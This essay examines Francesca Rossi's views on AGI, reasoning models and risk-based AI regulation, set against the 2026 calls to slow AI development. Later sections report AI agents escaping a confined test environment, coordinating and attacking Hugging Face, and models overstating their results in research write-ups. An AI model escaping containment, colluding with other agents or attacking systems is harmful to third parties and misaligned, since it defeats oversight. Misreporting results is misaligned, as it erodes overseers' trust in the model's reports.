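On graphs with 25 points, this combination solved 42% of the problems, while the reasoning model alone solved 2%. The other task was to repair programs containing a deliberately inserted bug. The combination fixed 70% of the Python programs and 73% of the C++ programs, compared with 37% and 40% for the reasoning model alone. Showing the reasoning model the earlier failed attempts helped it with bugs but hurt it with graphs. The researchers suspect this is because a bug needs only a local repair, whereas one wrong colour may mean starting again.

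These differences are large, but the comparison favours the combination. The fast model had many attempts and an exact report of its mistakes, while the reasoning model alone had one attempt and no report. In the debugging task, the feedback included a test the program had just failed, taken from the same hidden tests used for the final score. A fairer comparison would have given the reasoning model the same checker and the same number of tries. The experiment is convincing evidence that small models do much better with an exact checker, but it provides little evidence about whether the division into fast and slow thinking matters.

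### The case for scaling

The heads of the leading laboratories were much more optimistic than the survey respondents. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in February 2025 that "systems that start to point to AGI are coming into view", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that AGI could arrive as early as 2026. Fortune, which quotes both, adds that such predictions help justify hundreds of billions of dollars in spending on hardware and energy. Both men had an obvious interest in being believed, though IBM, whose own models are small, has an interest in the opposite conclusion.

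Their best argument is that Rossi's contrast between predicting and understanding may be false. A program that has to predict the last line of thousands of different calculations can memorise only so many of them. Past some point, the most efficient way to predict the answers is to learn how to calculate. On this view, a network acquires understanding piece by piece as its predictions improve, and a model that solves olympiad problems but gets a sum wrong has acquired some pieces before others.

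According to Johnson, writing for the University of California, four scholars at its San Diego campus, from philosophy, linguistics and data science, have argued in a comment for *Nature* that human-level AI is already here. The disagreement is partly about what "general intelligence" means. Someone who thinks it requires broad competence will accept the claim sooner than someone who thinks it requires reliability at everything a schoolchild can do.

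### Mathematics in 2026

Rossi said the weaknesses were especially apparent in mathematics, where the models have since improved most visibly. In September 2026, the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the revised Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest level of a benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI. The best score was about 5% when Epoch launched that level in July 2025, a few months after Rossi's interview.

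In October 2026 OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of one of the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. The next month, a committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, by Douglas, Gross and colleagues, but said OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work it rests on.

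This makes it hard to argue that models struggle to reason about unfamiliar problems, at least in mathematics. Grasping concepts matters less than Rossi suggested if a system can do all this without it.

Her claim about scaling has held up better. Between 2025 and 2026 developers made models bigger, but they also trained them more on reasoning, let them run programs and had them work in teams. The scores don't show how much each change contributed. The survey question was too vague to settle whether these changes count as "scaling up current approaches". A respondent who doubted in 2025 that scaling would be enough could say that the approaches changed, while a defender of scaling could say that they were the same approaches with more computing power.

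### Does a proof checker make a hybrid?

A proof checker is a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps by fixed rules, which makes it a clear example of symbolic software. When a model writes a proof and a checker verifies it, the pair closely resembles the arrangement Rossi described to Brodsky, in which a language model generates an answer and a symbolic component validates it.

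The neural network, however, came up with the ideas, which is the part most people would call reasoning. The checker can't suggest a lemma or recognize that a problem in physics resembles one in geometry. Proof checkers have also existed for decades without producing results like these, so the recent change must have come mainly from the models. On FrontierMath the checker contributes even less, because it compares the final answer with the correct one only after the model has finished.

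The interview supports two readings of Rossi's thesis. She may mean that people should not trust a model's reasoning until something exact has checked it. The Yang–Mills proof is a good example of why, since one bad step invalidates a very long proof and human referees miss bad steps. But she may instead mean that neural networks cannot reason well until developers build explicit logic into them, and the same proof is evidence against that.

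Developers often train reasoning models on problems whose answers a simple program can mark, and adjust the network towards whatever earned good marks. Exact rules may therefore have shaped a model's abilities even when no checker is running, which would give Rossi's view some support. But such a model is still far from half symbolic. A useful experiment would be to remove the checker from a current model, both while it works and when it submits, and count how many of its long proofs are correct. The more correct proofs it produces, the weaker the case for the stronger version of her thesis.

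### Where models still fail

Proof checkers can't help with questions that have no formal answer, and on those questions the evidence supports Rossi more. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October 2026, Epoch AI asked two models to invent an AI training method as good as one that human researchers had recently found and the models had not seen. The models could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models also overstated their results in their write-ups, which is similar to the confident error that Rossi complains of.

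The comparison is severe, because most human researchers would also fail to match a particular good idea on request. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method. The earlier models' failure also doesn't show that they lacked explicit logic. They had a checker of sorts, since they could run each method and measure how well it worked, but they still didn't find a good one. They seem to have lacked judgement about which ideas to try, and a symbolic component would not obviously supply that.

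Since the report, Rossi has moderated a debate on AGI between Holger Hoos, Eric Horvitz and Stuart Russell, which AIhub published as *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025), and another on perception and reality, which Smith (2026) introduced in *AAAI presidential panel*. Her role was to draw out other people's opinions, so neither debate counts as a restatement or revision of her own.

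Her research had already changed a little by then. In 2024 she said that generative AI lacked slow thinking. A year later, in the experiment with Khandelwal and colleagues, the slow solver was a text-generating neural network, and the only symbolic part left was the program that checked the answers.

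## Regulating uses of AI or slowing its development

Rossi's policy advice depends more on where AI causes harm than on whether general intelligence is near. In October 2023 she asked Italy's Chamber of Deputies to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Three years later, when the heads of leading laboratories were calling for slower development of the models, she replied that slowing a global process is impossible.

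### Rules for each use

Rossi recommended risk-based regulation to the deputies, with stricter rules for more dangerous uses of AI. A tool that ranks job applicants would get close scrutiny and one that recommends songs would get hardly any, even if both ran on the same model. She pointed out that many industries already have laws against discrimination, and wanted lawmakers to work out how to adapt them to AI. For example, a ban on rejecting job applicants because they are women should also apply when an employer uses software to screen them.

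She also wanted to divide duties along the supply chain among the people who collect and analyse data, those who train and test foundation models, those who build specialised models on top, the supplier of the finished product, and its user. She didn't specify what each would have to do. In hiring, a sensible division might make the data collector responsible for gathering CVs lawfully, the toolmaker for testing the ranking on real applicants, and the employer for having a person review rejections.

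Rossi gave the example of bias, which she said nobody can adequately find and correct in a foundation model, only in more specific models whose purpose and setting the developers know. This makes sense partly because the same pattern can be right in one use and wrong in another. A hospital may need a model to consider a patient's sex, because heart attacks can cause different symptoms in women, but an employer usually should not consider it. Removing the pattern from the foundation model would protect job applicants but harm patients.

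The size of a bias also depends on how people use the model's output. Suppose a model scores job applicants from 0 to 100. One employer interviews everyone who scores above 50, which is 60% of the men and 57% of the women. Another interviews only those who score above 80, which is 20% of the men and 10% of the women. With the same scores, women are almost as likely as men to get an interview with the first employer, but only half as likely with the second. Someone who tested the model without knowing the cut-off could not predict which result to expect.

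This is a good argument for testing at the point of use, but earlier testing is useful too. Before anyone builds a product on a model, its developer can check whether it associates doctors with men, and correcting the problem then helps everyone who builds on the model later. A small company that buys access to the model usually can't retrain it or look at its training data. Rossi's proposal allows for this earlier testing, since it also assigns duties to those who train foundation models.

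### The guide for policymakers

IBM's *What policymakers need to know about foundation models* has a different emphasis. It summarises a guide that Rossi wrote with Christina Montgomery and Joshua New of the IBM Policy Lab. They want rules to be "risk-based and appropriately focused on the deployers of AI systems", meaning the organisations that put AI to use. They also ask lawmakers to promote transparency, keep their approach flexible, distinguish between business models and study emerging risks carefully. The guide is compatible with what Rossi told the deputies, but a legislator who read only the summary could easily write a law that requires a lot of a bank using a model and very little of the company that trained it.

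Such a law would benefit IBM, which supplies other businesses with models and governance software. When the EU approved its AI Act in 2024, IBM issued a statement praising the law's risk-based approach and offering its product watsonx.governance to companies that had to comply. IBM's interest is a good reason to check the argument for rules on deployers, but it doesn't make the argument wrong, since the hospital and the employer do need different tests.

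### The call to slow down

By 2026 some leading developers were more worried about the models themselves. In June, Anthropic said it wanted the world to be able to slow or temporarily halt AI development if necessary (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). OpenAI argued in its own report that decisions about the pace "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group", and that democratic governments must determine the rules.

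Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also thought that lawmaking had fallen far behind. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that AI models could hardly program four years earlier but now wrote most of the code at the leading AI companies. He proposed that government should be able to stop dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). This is a model-based rule because officials would judge what a system can do before anyone had chosen a use for it.

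In late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), they asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI down if that ever becomes necessary, a weaker request than an immediate slowdown. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped with the wording and that he had discussed the "need" for slower development with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

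In September, Amodei (2026) called for slowing AI development itself in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. One of his two reasons was recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI helps build the next one faster. He thought this had begun to speed up progress drastically over the summer and could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.

The other was an incident at OpenAI in which the company's AI agents broke out of their confined environment during a test and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He gave no calculation for that forecast. His more general point, that the same fault does more damage if agents become more capable without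 becoming better behaved, doesn't depend on the date.

Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had. He did not propose halting training. Anthropic committed to giving such evaluators ongoing access similar to what employees have, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. Amodei also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

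Il Post's *Cosa vuol dire rallentare le AI* (2026) ("What slowing down AI means") describes how experts think a slowdown could work. Before training an experimental model, a company would announce its plan and set a threshold of ability. If the model crossed the threshold, the company would stop and run further checks before finishing it. These checks may miss an ability that the model hides or that nobody thought to test for.

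Amodei thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argues that an extra year or two of research on current models could now greatly reduce the risk. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned the idea into principles for legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable".

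Anthropic has interests too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed that everyone slow down. A general slowdown hurts the leader less than it hurts a company trying to catch up. The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry a few days before Amodei's essay appeared and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives".

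### Rossi's answer

On 7 October, Rossi discussed the issues behind the dispute with the Italian news site Formiche.net. Covato (2026), in *Chi saprà costruire fiducia vincerà la sfida dell'IA* ("Whoever can build trust will win the AI challenge"), asked her which present risks governments, companies and citizens underestimate. She named discrimination in employment, credit and health care, and people's declining confidence that they can establish what is true. She said the most underrated risk is perhaps over-reliance on machines, which can weaken people's ability to judge, learn and decide. She added that people talk a lot about how many jobs AI will transform but much less about training workers and redesigning their roles.

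This list strongly supports her position. Releasing new models more slowly would not help an applicant whom an existing model has unfairly rejected. A slowdown would help prepare workers, though, by giving them more time to train. In July, Altman gave a similar reason when he said developers might need to slow down voluntarily to let society catch up.

She also told Covato that safety and competitiveness do not conflict. In Covato's summary, Rossi expects the real competitive advantage of the coming years to come from reliable, trustworthy systems rather than the most powerful models. She made a narrower claim to the deputies in 2023, saying that companies should be open about their AI's capabilities, limits and risks because openness is a competitive advantage, not because a law requires it.

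Trust is profitable when the customer suffers from the failure and can recognise a safer product. A law firm embarrassed by invented cases will probably pay more for a tool that checks its citations. But job applicants don't choose the software that screens them, and Hugging Face didn't choose the agents that attacked it. Amodei has long relied on a similar mechanism he calls a "race to the top", in which customers and job candidates favour the more careful company, so its rivals copy it. He still believes in it, but he now also wants legislation and slower AI development.

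Rossi responded to the call for a slowdown on 26 November, at an event held by the Italian news agency Adnkronos. Pulcini (2026), in *Rallentare lo sviluppo dell'Ai è impossibile, ma si può integrare la governance* ("Slowing AI development is impossible, but governance can be built in"), quotes her as saying that "stopping or slowing a global process is impossible", because some people may agree to slow down and others may not. She also objected to the idea itself, saying that talk of slowing new capabilities treats their development as detached from the development of governance, according to the agency's report as carried in Zazoom's *Rallentare lo sviluppo dell'Ai è impossibile ma si può integrare la governance* (2026).

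This is unconvincing as a criticism of Amodei. His plan is to go slower so that safety work and outside checks can keep up. Even the 2023 pause letter asked laboratories to use the time to write safety protocols.

Her remark makes more sense as a description of what should happen instead. If developers build governance into their work from the start, they don't need a separate limit on the pace of development, because they will hold back any model that isn't ready. But then governance will sometimes slow development, since a check that never delays anything has little effect. Rossi seemed to accept this in 2023, when she told the deputies that consulting everyone affected by AI may look like a way of slowing technology down, but gets people faster to the real goal of human progress.

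### Whether a slowdown is possible

Rossi's claim of impossibility is strongest against a voluntary slowdown. Axios describes the laboratories as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. Suppose two laboratories each get 3 points if both slow down and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Racing is better for each laboratory whatever the other does (4 instead of 3, or 2 instead of 1), so both race and get 2, although both would prefer 3.

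A government can change the result by imposing a 2-point fine on any laboratory that races. Racing then brings 2 points instead of 4 when the other laboratory slows down, and 0 instead of 2 when the other races, so slowing down is better in both cases. A slowdown is therefore possible among companies that answer to the same government, if that government wants one. In September the Trump administration did not want a slowdown and opposed new rules, according to Il Post.

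Rossi's argument is strongest on enforcement, since no government can fine both American and Chinese laboratories, and a slowdown binds only those who join. If the companies that join are a year ahead of everyone else, they can lose only about a year before someone less careful overtakes them. Amodei recognises this problem, so he wants to keep restricting exports to China while seeking an agreement with it. Il Post mentions another approach, in which governments limit the computing power a company may use for training. Processors are physical objects, so inspectors can count them more easily than they can judge a model's abilities, but a country that refuses inspections can still go ahead with development.

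Rossi gave one of the better arguments that an agreement is possible when she said in October that no country wants systems that escape control or that people use for large-scale cyberattacks. If governments fear such systems enough, racing would lose its appeal even without a penalty, and the main difficulty would be verifying that the other side has kept its word. Rossi drew a more modest conclusion, that countries could converge on technical standards, testing methods and the sharing of safety practices, partly through the OECD and the United Nations. There is some evidence for this. Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline falls far short of a shared limit on the pace of AI development, but such a limit would require shared tests like those Rossi proposed.

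### Dangers that come before any use

The attack on Hugging Face is a hard case for rules that focus on deployers. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, investigated it in August 2026 and found that large numbers of supposedly isolated agents had communicated and worked together. OpenAI was still testing what the agents could do, so no bank or hospital had chosen a use for them. A law could treat OpenAI as the deployer of its own agents, but that would in effect regulate the developer.

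The EU's AI Act regulates both AI models and their uses. Since August 2025 it has required providers of general-purpose models, roughly what IBM calls foundation models, to document them, publish a summary of their training data and adopt a copyright policy, with some exemptions for open-source models. Providers of the most powerful models must also test them, assess and reduce large-scale risks from their development and use, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers who don't comply.

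The Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit, are closer to what Rossi proposed, but an amendment postponed most of them to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For now, European law regulates the developer of a powerful model more than an employer who uses it to sort applicants, which anyone who shares Rossi's worry about discrimination has good reason to regret.

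Her side can also fairly object that computing power is a crude measure of danger. A small model that reads cancer scans badly may hurt more people than a large one that drafts marketing emails, and only a rule about uses would distinguish between them. That objection holds for most of the harms on her October list, but not for agents that attack other companies during a test, or for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, because the person misusing it will not fill in a deployer's risk assessment. In those cases only the developer can act early enough. Rossi could support duties on developers without giving up her principle, since the list she gave the deputies already included the people who train and test foundation models.
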